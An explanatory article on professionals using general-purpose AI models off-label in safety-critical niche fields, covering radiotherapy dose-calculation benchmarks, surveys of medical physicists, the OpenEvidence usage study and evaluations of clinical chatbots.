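# General-purpose AI models in small safety-critical specialties that nobody tests them for

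## What off-label use of an AI model means

Off-label use of an AI model means using a general-purpose model for a purpose its developer did not test or offer it for. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are built for many tasks rather than for a particular profession. The term comes from medicine, where a doctor prescribes a drug "off label" when its approval does not cover the intended use. Doctors, engineers, lawyers and medical physicists now ask general-purpose models questions from their own work, and in some of that work a wrong answer can injure or kill someone.

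Suppose a physicist in a hospital radiotherapy department wants to check how many monitor units, the units in which the treatment machine measures out radiation, will deliver the prescribed dose to a tumour. The physicist types the prescription, the depth of the tumour, the field size and the machine's calibration data into a free chatbot, which returns a number and several lines of working. This example is invented but ordinary. *An Australasian survey on the use of ChatGPT* (Norris, Kron and colleagues, 2025) found that, of 101 medical physicists, 79% used language models for work and 77% had no paid version.

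One step in the calculation corrects for distance. If the department calibrates its machine at a point d centimetres deep in water, with the water's surface 100 cm from the radiation source, the calibration point is 100 + d cm from the source. The tumour, however, is placed at the isocentre, the point about which the machine rotates, which is only 100 cm from the source. Because intensity falls with the square of distance, this difference raises the dose per monitor unit at the tumour by a factor of ((100 + d)/100)², and the number of units has to be reduced by the same factor. When d is 1.5 cm, the factor is 1.03, so leaving it out gives the patient 3% too much radiation. The example comes from *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a set of test calculations for language models, where the excess ranged from 3.0% to 6.5% depending on the energy of the beam. The wrong answer looks right because each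 line of working follows from the one before, even though a term is missing.

### Off-label prescribing

To sell a drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for the uses listed in its labelling. According to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use when they judge it medically appropriate. This can mean treating a different disease, giving a different dose, or using a different form, such as a solution instead of a capsule.

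Clinicians have this freedom because the FDA regulates drugs and their makers, while the states regulate clinicians, as Bodie (2021) describes in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, a briefing for the US Congress. Makers have much less freedom to promote off-label uses than clinicians have to prescribe for them. In 2018 AstraZeneca settled a case in which Texas accused it of promoting Seroquel, an antipsychotic labelled for adults, for use in children.

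The standard estimate of off-label prescribing in the United States uses data from 2001. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, looked at 160 commonly prescribed drugs and classed 21% of their uses as off-label, and 73% of those off-label uses had little or no scientific support. Other estimates range from 12% to 38% of prescriptions, according to Bodie, and the rate for a single drug can fall far outside that range. Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025), in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, estimated that Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for trazodone in 2019. The FDA has approved trazodone only for depression, but at least 85% of those prescriptions were for something else, often insomnia or anxiety.

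Off-label uses often have thin evidence, but that is not part of the definition. Bodie cites a count of 451 uses of cancer drugs accepted in a leading reference work. Of these, 56% were off-label, and 91% of the off-label uses had one of the work's top two grades of evidence. The high grades are not very surprising, since the count started from uses that experts had already accepted, but they show that a use can be both off-label and well supported.

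The risk to patients from off-label prescribing appears to be associated much more with missing evidence than with missing approval. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 patients of primary care clinics in Quebec through 151,305 new prescriptions. After adjustment for differences between the patients and drugs, adverse events were 44% more frequent for off-label than for on-label use. The excess was 54% where the off-label use lacked strong evidence and 10% where it had strong evidence, and the margin of error for the 10% figure included no difference. Because doctors chose who got which drug, the study cannot rule out that off-label patients were sicker in ways the records missed.

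### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Using a drug off-label means using it for a purpose that regulators have not approved. No regulator has approved a general-purpose AI model for any purpose, and its developer offers it for almost everything, so applying the term "off-label" to a model requires a substitute for the label. There are three candidates, none of them very good.

Like a drug label, a developer's usage policy tells users what they may and may not do, but it isn't based on trials, and a use can comply with the policy without anyone having tested it. Published test results are closer to a drug label because they report how a model performed on named tasks, but users have to work out whether their own task resembles any of them. Medical device authorisation is a label in the full sense, because a regulator clears a product for specific indications. General-purpose chatbots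 mostly fall outside that system because the law goes by the maker's stated purpose. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that in the European Union, a tool such as ChatGPT does not become a medical device merely because other people use it as one.

Gary Weissman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether instructions could keep a model within a labelled use. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, he described giving simulated clinical cases to GPT-4 and Llama-3, models that are now several generations old. His team included examples of answers that would keep software outside the FDA's definition of a device, and ran every input five times. The models still gave device-like advice, most often in simulated emergencies. A doctor has to decide to use a drug off-label, whereas a chatbot will answer questions on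 any subject. Weissman suggested either better methods of confining a model to its indication or a new kind of authorisation for "generalized" decision support. He preferred the second, but conceded that nobody yet knows how to ensure safety across so broad a scope.

Some writers think the novelty of off-label AI use is overstated. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* points out that regulators have long dealt with clinicians who use devices and medicines outside their intended purpose, and that this experience is worth drawing on. The point is strongest for the products the paper discusses, language models built and sold for medicine, because they have an intended purpose and one can say exactly when a doctor steps outside it, which is usually not possible with a general-purpose model.

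Off-label use of drugs and of AI models also differs in record-keeping. Eguale and colleagues could compare on-label with off-label drug use only because the Quebec clinics' software recorded what each drug was for and how the treatment turned out. A physicist's session with a free chatbot usually isn't recorded in the patient's record, so nobody can later count such sessions or connect them with harm.

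Only one idea from the analogy applies here, that off-label means untested for the purpose. An off-label use isn't necessarily forbidden or bad. Three claims each need their own evidence: that a profession uses a model, that nobody has tested the model on the profession's work, and that the model does this work badly.

Nusrat's results show how much the last two can differ. He found no earlier study that had graded language models on a computed physical quantity with its unit, which is what the physicist with the dose question needs. In October 2026 he gave such calculations to 12 models. GPT-6 Astra got all of its 300 right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the distance factor in 19 of the 20 problems of the kind described above, and in some answers it wrote that the set-up needed no such factor. Before that month, physicists relying on either model would have had the same published evidence to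 go on, but for these problems GPT-6 Astra would have given them the right number of monitor units and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would nearly always have given them too many.

Nusrat works at a university and a hospital research institute, not for the developer of any of these models. His test reduced how much of the use is untested, but it did not make dose calculation something the developers offer. Similarly, an academic trial can support an off-label prescription without changing the label.

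### Small fields and grave errors

"Safety-critical" has a settled meaning in engineering. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, applies it to systems whose failure could kill people or do significant damage to property or the environment. *Safety Critical*, from the engineering association IEEE, adds that such systems need evidence of reliability before anyone deploys them. Applied to work, the term covers tasks in which an error can kill, injure or cause comparably serious harm. Dose calculation and structural design clearly qualify. Legal work qualifies when a client's liberty is at stake, but other legal work is borderline.

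A low-volume specialty is a field with too few practitioners or cases to repay the cost of a product or test made for it. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that Australia and New Zealand together have about 700 medical physicists. The threshold varies with what a product or test costs and what users will pay. Many such fields form a long tail, in which each accounts for little use of AI but together they account for a good deal.

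Assurance is the evidence that a tool is safe enough for a stated use, and the work of producing that evidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* refers to ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Safety-critical work needs more assurance than most work does, but a low-volume specialty has less money to pay for it.

Drug makers make a similar calculation. Some off-label prescribing exists, Bodie writes, because manufacturers have chosen not to pay to add a use to the label, and they have even less reason to do so once doctors already prescribe the drug for that use. Children and people with rare diseases are among the patients who often get drugs off label, according to *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*. Cancer patients often do too, even though cancer is a large market, largely because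 practice changes faster than labels do.

A professional may turn to a general-purpose model because no AI tool has been built for the profession. In other cases a tool exists, but the employer has not bought it, it has never left the laboratory that built it, or it does not cover the professional's question. Doctors prescribe drugs off label for much the same reasons: no approved drug treats the disease, the approved one costs too much, or it is not labelled for the patient's age group.

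Telling these situations apart in practice takes some care. *RTPhy‐ChatBot* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for radiotherapy physicists that draws its answers from the reports of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. An AI tool for this profession therefore exists, but it is a research prototype in Beijing, of little help to a physicist elsewhere who has no access to it. A tool for looking things up in reports also may not suit the task of computing monitor units. The remedies differ too. If no product exists, someone needs to build or test one. If a product exists but physicists cannot get it, the problem is price and distribution. If a product does not cover the task, the gap is dangerous mainly when the user does not know about it.

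### What a benchmark score covers

Most published evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. In one well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its score is evidence about the phenomenon.

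That link is often weak. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle awkward ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

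Professional exams have the same weakness when used as evidence of how well a model would do professional work. *Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy* reports that ChatGPT-5 Pro averaged above 90% on three Japanese radiotherapy certification exams. Exams of that kind test whether the model chooses the right answer, whereas a physicist has to produce a number with a unit. In law, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the American bar exam but frequently cited non-existent cases when questions involved obscure or local jurisdictions. False content presented as fact is called hallucination. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models are much stronger, but the bar exam still does not measure whether a model can find a little-known local ruling.

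Even when a test uses the right kind of task, its average score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7% on Nusrat's 600 calculations, but half of its 38 errors came from omitting the distance factor. It failed 19 of the 20 problems that needed the factor and scored about 97% on the rest. A difference of a point or two between models means little, because each score rests on one answer per problem and medical physicists have yet to review the problems. When the five cheapest models took the whole test again, their calculation scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. These limitations matter much less for a result as large as 19 failures in 20. Nusrat advises departments to test a model on the calculations they will actually use, as they would with any other clinical software.

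### Four questions to ask of each case

Whether a use is safety-critical depends on who uses the model and what they use it for. "Medical physicists use ChatGPT" could mean they use it for an email to a colleague or for a patient's dose, and only the use for a patient's dose is safety-critical.

Before someone uses a model for a safety-critical calculation, it may have been tested on that same calculation, on a related task, on an exam or not at all. Any testing may have been done by the developer, the employer or an outsider.

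An account of off-label use should cover what went right as well as what went wrong, including near misses that a colleague caught. Failures reach courts and newspapers but successes rarely do, so a collection of known cases will make models look worse than they are.

For the physicist with the dose question, a second physicist might check the answer by repeating the calculation by hand, on the hospital's time. If nobody repeats it, the hospital saves an hour or so of work, and the patient bears the risk that the answer is wrong.

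## Doctors who consult AI outside their own specialty

Doctors often ask AI about fields they did not specialise in. On 15 October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of OpenEvidence by Patel, Finlayson and colleagues. OpenEvidence uses language models to answer clinicians' questions and links each answer to its sources. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 clinicians in the United States sent it about 271 million questions. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* that physicians are often using AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

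### The OpenEvidence study

OpenEvidence had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. The average user went from asking 18.0 questions a month to 39.5, according to Yesil (2026) in *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*. Jena contrasted this growth with electronic health records, which American medicine adopted slowly and only after government regulation. Most OpenEvidence users seem to have kept using it. The Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence*, a commentary on the study, that 90% of users came back from one month to the next.

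Physicians made up 58% of the users. The rest were nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and other clinicians. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5 questions a month, compared with 37.1 for physicians. Physicians within ten years of graduation used the service at 2.54 times the rate that their share of the physician workforce would predict. The ratio was 2.00 for oncologists and haematologists and 1.88 for specialists in internal medicine, but 0.24 for radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons, whose work involves more imaging and procedures.

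Patel and colleagues had a language model sort 38.8 million of the questions, about one in seven, by purpose and topic (Gesund.at, *KI im Praxisalltag*, 2026). Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of these questions. Treatment and management alone made up 33.1%, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. A question counted as outside the specialty when its topic did not belong to the physician's primary field. The share of such questions ranged from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians.

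The 88% figure may overstate how often emergency doctors ask about topics outside their own work. Emergency medicine has few topics of its own, and a classifier that files questions by organ will assign heart attacks to cardiology and seizures to neurology, though emergency doctors treat both all the time. This explanation applies less well to oncologists, since cancer medicine has fairly clear boundaries, but their patients also have diabetes and failing kidneys. Even in the specialty with the lowest share, more than a third of the questions were about another specialty.

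OpenEvidence is built for clinicians and offered to them for this purpose, so a doctor who asks it a medical question is not using a model off-label. The study therefore shows how much doctors want help in unfamiliar fields, but not that they take such questions to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The researchers also did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, as Jeannot points out. These ties are a weak reason to doubt the count of users and questions. It comes from the company's own logs, and outsiders could hardly have made it without the company's help. The ties would matter much more if the researchers had graded the answers.

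### General chatbots in hospitals

American doctors appear to prefer medical AI tools to general-purpose ones. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service, 45% used the medical tool OpenEvidence, nearly triple the share that used ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026). That still implies that a little over 15% used ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool.

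More recent surveys find more use of AI overall but give less detail about which tools doctors use. More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, most often to summarise research and standards of care, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026). Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed American hospitalists, who care for patients admitted to hospital. Two-thirds had taken up AI without oversight from their institution. They used it mainly as an extra aid to decisions and preferred a platform made for medicine. Most used it in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters.

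The clearest evidence that doctors take unusual cases to general chatbots comes from an old Swedish survey. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson and Holmén (2026) analysed what 357 physicians wrote in the survey between December 2023 and January 2024, when ChatGPT was about a year old. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the employer's authorisation. Petersson and Holmén also count physicians' use of ChatGPT as unauthorised at a level above the employer, because ChatGPT had not gone through the assessment that European device law requires of tools for clinical purposes.

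Some of the Swedish physicians described the chatbot as a colleague they could ask for a second opinion. They asked it about rare cases and for differential diagnoses, which are lists of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Others used it for letters and documentation, to keep up with research, or out of curiosity. Their reasons included heavy workloads, gaps in their hospitals' systems, and difficulty getting knowledge through the usual channels.

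About 64% of the physicians approached responded, which is high for a survey of doctors. But Petersson and Holmén sorted free-text answers by theme, which helps show how people use a tool but is poorly suited to measuring how many do. The survey shows that some doctors asked an untested chatbot about rare cases within a year or so of its release. It cannot show whether this was common, and it was done too early to describe practice in late 2026.

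Newer evidence from Europe is similar. On 24 November 2026 the researcher Júlia Keserű published an investigation with Liberties, a civil rights organisation, for which her team interviewed more than 50 hospital employees, academics and patient advocates. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 summarised it from reporting by EUobserver in *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026). Doctors under pressure in public hospitals were using ChatGPT and Gemini for help with diagnosis or records without formal approval. Some were entering patients' data without removing names and other identifying details.

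Keserű blames the rules in large part. Hospital managers told the team that European law on data and AI is cumbersome and often contradicts itself. EU-funded health start-ups struggled to get their tools into public hospitals. If she is right, some European doctors use a general chatbot because the suitable products that exist cannot reach them. Gesund.at reports that OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU in spring 2026, which removed one alternative. Keserű also warns that simpler rules could remove basic protections for patients, and she does not conclude that Europe should simply deregulate.

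As with the Swedish answers, people who agree to interviews about AI in hospitals may be more involved with it than their colleagues, and fifty interviews across a continent can't show how common its use is. The interviews also mix diagnosis with paperwork. Pasting a discharge letter into Gemini to shorten it risks the patient's privacy, but asking Gemini for a diagnosis risks the patient's health as well.

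### Instructions that did not hold

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) reported that GPT-4 and Llama-3 gave device-like advice despite instructions not to. The researchers started from the FDA's guidance on when software that supports clinical decisions counts as a medical device. Broadly, software can stay outside the definition if a clinician can review the basis of its recommendation. The guidance assumes that nobody can do this adequately in an emergency where minutes count, so specific advice in such an emergency is device-like almost by definition.

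In each simulated case, a clinician entered a patient's details and asked for advice, then asked again as the patient's condition changed. The researchers gave the models either one or several examples of a non-device answer, ran each input five times, and calculated the proportion of those five answers that met their criteria.

The instructions failed in a wide range of clinical settings. Weissman told Penn LDI that when a patient was probably in cardiac arrest, both models advised calling the emergency services and giving aspirin. A bystander could do those things, but both models also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing a catheter in a vein, which takes training. Much of the advice was reasonable, and the experiment was not designed to measure how often it was wrong.

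Newer models may follow such instructions better. Commercial incentives have also changed. According to a Miami Herald article, competition to answer doctors' questions is growing, and OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians. A doctor who uses the ordinary ChatGPT on a phone isn't using the version offered for medicine, although the conversation may look much the same.

### How good the answers are

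Jeannot notes that most published evaluations of medical AI concern diagnosis or exam questions, whereas doctors mostly ask about treatment. Answers about treatment are also harder to mark, because for many patients there is no single correct plan. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four short cases of the kind in which good hospital doctors disagree. They put each case to six models, five times per model, for a total of 120 answers.

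The six models recommended different things, as six doctors might. More surprisingly, they often contradicted their earlier answers when given exactly the same prompt again. OpenEvidence, the only medical product among them, was the most consistent. Consistency is useful, but it cannot show that advice is good in cases without an agreed answer. A doctor who asks once, gets a firm recommendation and acts on it would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite.

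Two larger comparisons of medical products and general models in 2026 reached opposite results. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, gave both kinds of model three sets of clinical questions, and the medical products did worse. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence, and graders judged the answers without knowing which tool had written them. Jena is an author of both this paper and the JAMA study.

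The two studies may disagree partly because their questions came from users of different tools. The real questions in the NYU test came from doctors using a general model inside the hospital's own system, while those of Feng and colleagues came from users of OpenEvidence. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* points out that each kind of tool did well on questions from its own users. People learn to phrase questions in a way that works for the tool they have. The graders also differed. In the NYU study, three physicians from a pool of 12 marked each answer to the real questions, whereas Feng and colleagues used 149 physicians and matched each question to a grader from the right specialty. Matching by specialty is clearly better for questions outside the asker's field, since a generalist grader may miss the same errors as the doctor who asked.

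Neither comparison singles out rare diseases or children, and a doctor cannot learn much about a tool's accuracy in those areas from its average score on a general test. If 620 questions are spread evenly over 30 specialties, each gets about 21. A tool could answer 20 questions from one specialty correctly and still have a true error rate there as high as 14%, because a tool with that error rate has about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of getting all 20 right. Specialties are also broad, so 20 questions on children's medicine might include one on a rare metabolic disease, or none.

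The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only 11 studies, some of them confined to niche fields, so research on OpenEvidence alone does not fill the gap. The product did best where guidelines gave a clear structure, and its accuracy varied in complex cases. Unlike early chatbots, it did not invent citations, but it sometimes misread the papers it cited. It also tended to reinforce what the doctor had already decided, which limits the harm from a wrong answer when the doctor's plan is sound but offers little protection when the plan is wrong.

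Rao and colleagues studied general models on the market in 2025, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Models that scored highly on separate tasks did not make reliable decisions throughout a patient's encounter with a doctor. Models optimised for reasoning did better than earlier ones but did not close the gap. The researchers concluded that off-the-shelf models had not yet reached the level required for safe deployment. Better models have since replaced those studied, so this conclusion shouldn't be applied to the ones doctors have now.

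### When no specialist is within reach

Doctors far from any specialist have the strongest case for consulting AI. Such a doctor may be treating a sick child and suspect a disease that the textbooks on the shelf hardly mention. A tool that suggests the right test, or just the right name to search for, could save days. In Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac says that a consultation helps most with questions outside one's own specialty, where the clinician is also least able to recognise a wrong answer.

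A doctor who can't spot an AI tool's errors may still benefit from using it, if the tool errs less often than the doctor would alone. Suppose a family doctor working alone handles 70 out of 100 unfamiliar cases correctly, and a tool gives the right advice in 90. If the doctor follows the tool every time, 20 more patients get the right treatment. A specialist who would have handled 95 of the cases correctly alone would do worse by following the same tool blindly, but the specialist is also the most likely to notice its mistakes.

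Now suppose the cases are rare childhood diseases, and the tool is right in only 60 of 100. The same habit that helped 20 patients before now harms ten. The doctor may not be able to tell the difference from the answers, which can be fluent and come with references in both situations. The most important factor is how accurate the tool is in that field compared with what the doctor would otherwise do, and an isolated doctor cannot measure this. The tool's average accuracy across many fields is the poorest guide for rare diseases, where a good answer would help most.

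Doctors do not seem to make up for this by trusting AI less. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated advice from AI as highly as advice from a human specialist, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. Equal trust is sensible if the advice is equally good, but it becomes a problem in fields where the AI is worse than the specialist, because doctors need to be more suspicious there and have little reason to be.

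Citations are the usual answer to this worry, and they help somewhat, because a doctor can check whether the paper supports the advice. But according to an editorial published with the JAMA study, a citation doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the paper correctly or that the paper applies to the patient. A paediatric specialist would see at once that a trial enrolled only adults, or that its dose was for a different form of the disease, while a doctor new to the field might read the same abstract and feel reassured.

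Doctors also need knowledge of their own to check an AI's answers, and they may lose it if they habitually ask the AI instead. Bihorac cites a study by Scarampi and colleagues at University College London, who scanned the brains of 36 young adults while they looked at pictures. The researchers told them to remember the pictures, forget them, or rely on a reminder that would come with the test. A computer model trained to tell remembering from forgetting classed 76% of the reminder trials as forgetting. This task is very different from learning to treat kidney failure, and neither this experiment nor the JAMA study shows that doctors are losing skill. Still, the heaviest users of OpenEvidence are at the start of their careers. Bihorac proposes testing residents without the tool at the beginning and end of their training and recording how often they verify its answers, which would provide much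 of the missing evidence.

Doctors have partial remedies in the meantime. Jeannot advises them to open the sources behind any answer that will guide treatment, and to be stricter about this the further the question is from their own practice. Landon and colleagues suggest asking the model again or asking a second one. Asking again will reveal inconsistent answers, but not a mistake the model repeats every time, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always did with the distance factor in Nusrat's radiotherapy test. When the answer will decide a child's treatment and the child can safely wait an hour, a remote doctor probably does better to phone a specialist and read them the chatbot's suggestion.

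## Radiotherapy physics, a small profession that wrote its own tests

Medical physicists in radiotherapy make sure the machine delivers the dose the doctor prescribed. They calibrate each treatment beam, calculate the monitor units for each field, and check one another's calculations and treatment plans. Some also design the shielding of treatment rooms or estimate the dose from radioactive drugs. Like many doctors, they have started using general chatbots at work, and since 2023 they have written several tests of how well the chatbots answer questions about their field.

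A wrong calibration is worse than a wrong calculation for one patient, because it changes how much radiation each monitor unit delivers to everyone treated on that machine. If a physicist's slip leaves a beam 3% too strong on a machine that treats 30 patients a day, all 30 will get 3% too much radiation until someone measures the beam again, even though every one of their plans is correct. The International Commission on Radiological Protection has collected case histories of major radiotherapy accidents. According to Nusrat, these histories trace the accidents to calibration errors, wrong data in planning systems and changes that nobody had checked independently.

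Physicists protect patients mainly by double-checking their work. Professional guidance recommends verifying every monitor-unit calculation before treatment with a separate algorithm and separate data, and a second physicist reviews the plan. At one institution whose incident data Nusrat cites, these reviews missed most of the errors they could have caught. A chatbot might therefore be useful as an extra checker, but it might also supply wrong numbers that a busy reviewer overlooks.

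### What physicists use chatbots for

The survey of Australia and New Zealand by Norris and colleagues ran for 18 days in early 2025. Of its 101 respondents, 79% used language models at work and 77% had no paid version. The second figure includes people who never use a model at work. Among those who do, at least 71% relied on free versions, a minimum that assumes all 23 or so paying respondents were among the 80 or so work users. Norris and colleagues infer that employers either don't know about this use or don't think it worth paying for.

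The 79% is probably too high for the profession as a whole, because physicists who already used ChatGPT had more reason to answer a survey about it. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and a post on the professional college's website. But respondents had to give their names to enter a prize draw for a T-shirt, which may have discouraged some from admitting to use their hospital had not authorised. Even if nobody outside the sample used a language model at work, the 80 users would make up about 11% of the workforce of about 700.

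The survey is much less informative about whether any of this use was safety-critical. The most common categories were "professional use" (54%), education and learning (54%), and coding and technical tasks (53%). "Professional use" is too broad to settle this, and coding could mean a script that makes a graph for a talk, which can't hurt anyone, or one that processes beam data, which could repeat its error for every patient, much as a bad calibration does. Most respondents (82%) thought language models made their work more efficient, but only 59% thought the models made it better.

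Konnerth, Altay-Langguth and colleagues (2025) asked more specific questions in the *CHAT-RT study*. They wrote to all 1,213 members of the German Society of Radiation Oncology, who work in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Of the 159 people who completed the form, 87 were radiation oncologists, the doctors who prescribe radiotherapy, and only 18 were medical physicists. Twenty-four respondents (15.1%) had used ChatGPT for technical questions about radiotherapy, and 16 of them were satisfied with it. Of the 56 who had used it for administrative work, 53 were satisfied.

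The satisfaction rate is based on only 24 people, so its margin of error runs from about 47% to 82%. Konnerth and colleagues also acknowledge that people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, which could have inflated the ratings. Satisfaction also doesn't measure accuracy, since a user who overlooks a mistake will still be satisfied.

The date of the survey is also unclear. The paper's abstract gives April to June 2024, but its methods section gives the same months of 2025. The difference matters because ChatGPT improved so much in that year. Nearly half the respondents had a free account with ChatGPT 3.5, a model from late 2022, which suggests the earlier date. Either way, respondents were describing their experience with models that are now obsolete.

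Together, the two surveys show that some radiotherapy professionals use general chatbots for technical work, but they can't show how many physicists have based a patient's treatment on a chatbot's answer.

### The Mayo Clinic exam

The first test of language models in this field came from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics* (Holmes, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experienced physicist wrote 100 new multiple-choice questions, 17 of which required a calculation. New questions mattered because published ones, with their answers, may be in a model's training data.

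Nine people from the profession took the exam: four certified physicists, three residents and two research fellows. They had three hours and a basic calculator, but no books. GPT-4 took the exam five times and on average scored higher than the nine people, though the physicists were better at the calculations. Six engineers and computer scientists with no training in the subject did about as well as random guessing.

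Holmes and colleagues then took the nine physicists' most common answer to each question as the group's answer. This raised the physicists' score by 23 points, to well above GPT-4's. Doing the same with GPT-4's five attempts raised its score by only one point.

Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If nine people each have a 70% chance of getting a question right, and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. GPT-4's errors were closely related across attempts. It got 67 questions right every time and 14 wrong every time, so asking it again rarely helped. Holmes and colleagues concede that the comparison may be unfair, because one physicist who took the same exam five times might also repeat mistakes.

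The finding still matters to hospitals because a second check relies on the same principle. Two physicists who check each other's work catch errors partly because they have different blind spots. If both consult the same chatbot, they lose some of that protection, which can happen even when the chatbot is more accurate than either of them.

The Mayo group has since given the exam to five newer models (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2024, *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*). GPT-3.5 had scored about 54% and GPT-4 about 76%. GPT-4o scored 90%, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 94%, which was better than the physicists' majority vote.

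By then the questions had been public for more than a year, so the researchers shuffled the answer options five times. Shuffling keeps a model from scoring well by memorising the letter of each correct option, but not by memorising the answer itself.

### "None of the above"

Both Mayo studies therefore included a harder version of the exam, in which "None of the above" replaced the correct option in every question. One of the easier questions is which of four particles an electric field cannot accelerate. The answer is neutrons, which have no charge, and the other options are protons, electrons and positrons. A model can get this right simply because "neutron" often appears in similar passages. Once "None of the above" replaces "neutrons", the model has to work out that an electric field can accelerate the other three.

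In calculation questions, the change shows whether a model calculated the answer or only estimated it. A model with a rough estimate will pick the nearest number on the list, while one that does the calculation will get a result that isn't there.

GPT-4 got none of the 17 altered calculation questions right when it had to answer without explaining itself. When Holmes and colleagues told it to explain first and then answer, it got 11 right (65%), only one fewer than on the original versions under the same instruction. Most of its trouble with the calculations evidently came from having to answer without working through them first.

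Even when GPT-4 explained its answers first, it got nearly half of the other questions wrong with the familiar answer removed. It scored 55% on the whole altered exam. Subtracting the 11 calculations it got right leaves 44 correct answers to the 83 other questions, or 53%.

All five models in the 2024 retest also did much worse on the altered exam. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 24% of the calculation questions right with a plain instruction and 68% when Wang and colleagues told it to explain its reasoning and work step by step. The same instruction improved the overall scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o by only about one point, though these two were already the best on the altered questions.

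The Mayo researchers treat the altered exam as a test of deductive reasoning, but a model's score could also fall because the model is biased against choosing "None of the above", even after ruling out the other options. That option is the right answer to every question in the altered exam, unlike in exams for people. The researchers did not give the altered exam to physicists, so there is no human score to compare with. Some physicists might also have made mistakes at first, though they would soon have noticed that the answer was always the same.

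### Newer exams

More recent models have done well on most exams of this kind. For *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025), Hu, Eidex and colleagues at Emory University wrote 150 questions in the style of the American board exam for medical physicists. GPT-5 got 136 right (90.7%) without being allowed to write out any reasoning, which was above the estimated pass mark for people.

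*Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy*, published in January 2026, used the certification exams that Japan held from 2020 to 2023. On the 556 questions from the medical physicists' exam, ChatGPT-5 Pro averaged 95.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.4% and Grok 4 83.7%. The examining boards don't publish the answers, so experienced physicists and radiation oncologists worked them out.

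All five models answered one question from the radiologists' exam incorrectly. It concerned a technique that reduces the dose to the heart in patients with cancer of the left breast, who take a deep breath and hold it during treatment. The models accepted a statement that the patient should breathe out. The Japanese words for inhalation and exhalation differ by a single character, and the researchers suspect that the models confused them. A physicist would be unlikely to make this mistake, because the technique depends on the movement of the chest.

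In a study from China, *Benchmarking large language models*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,053 practice questions for an exam that radiotherapy technologists and physicists take. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, got 66.1% right overall but only 34.4% on quality assurance, the routine testing of machines and procedures. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%. The Chinese model DeepSeek, in its expert setting, scored 99.8%, with two mistakes.

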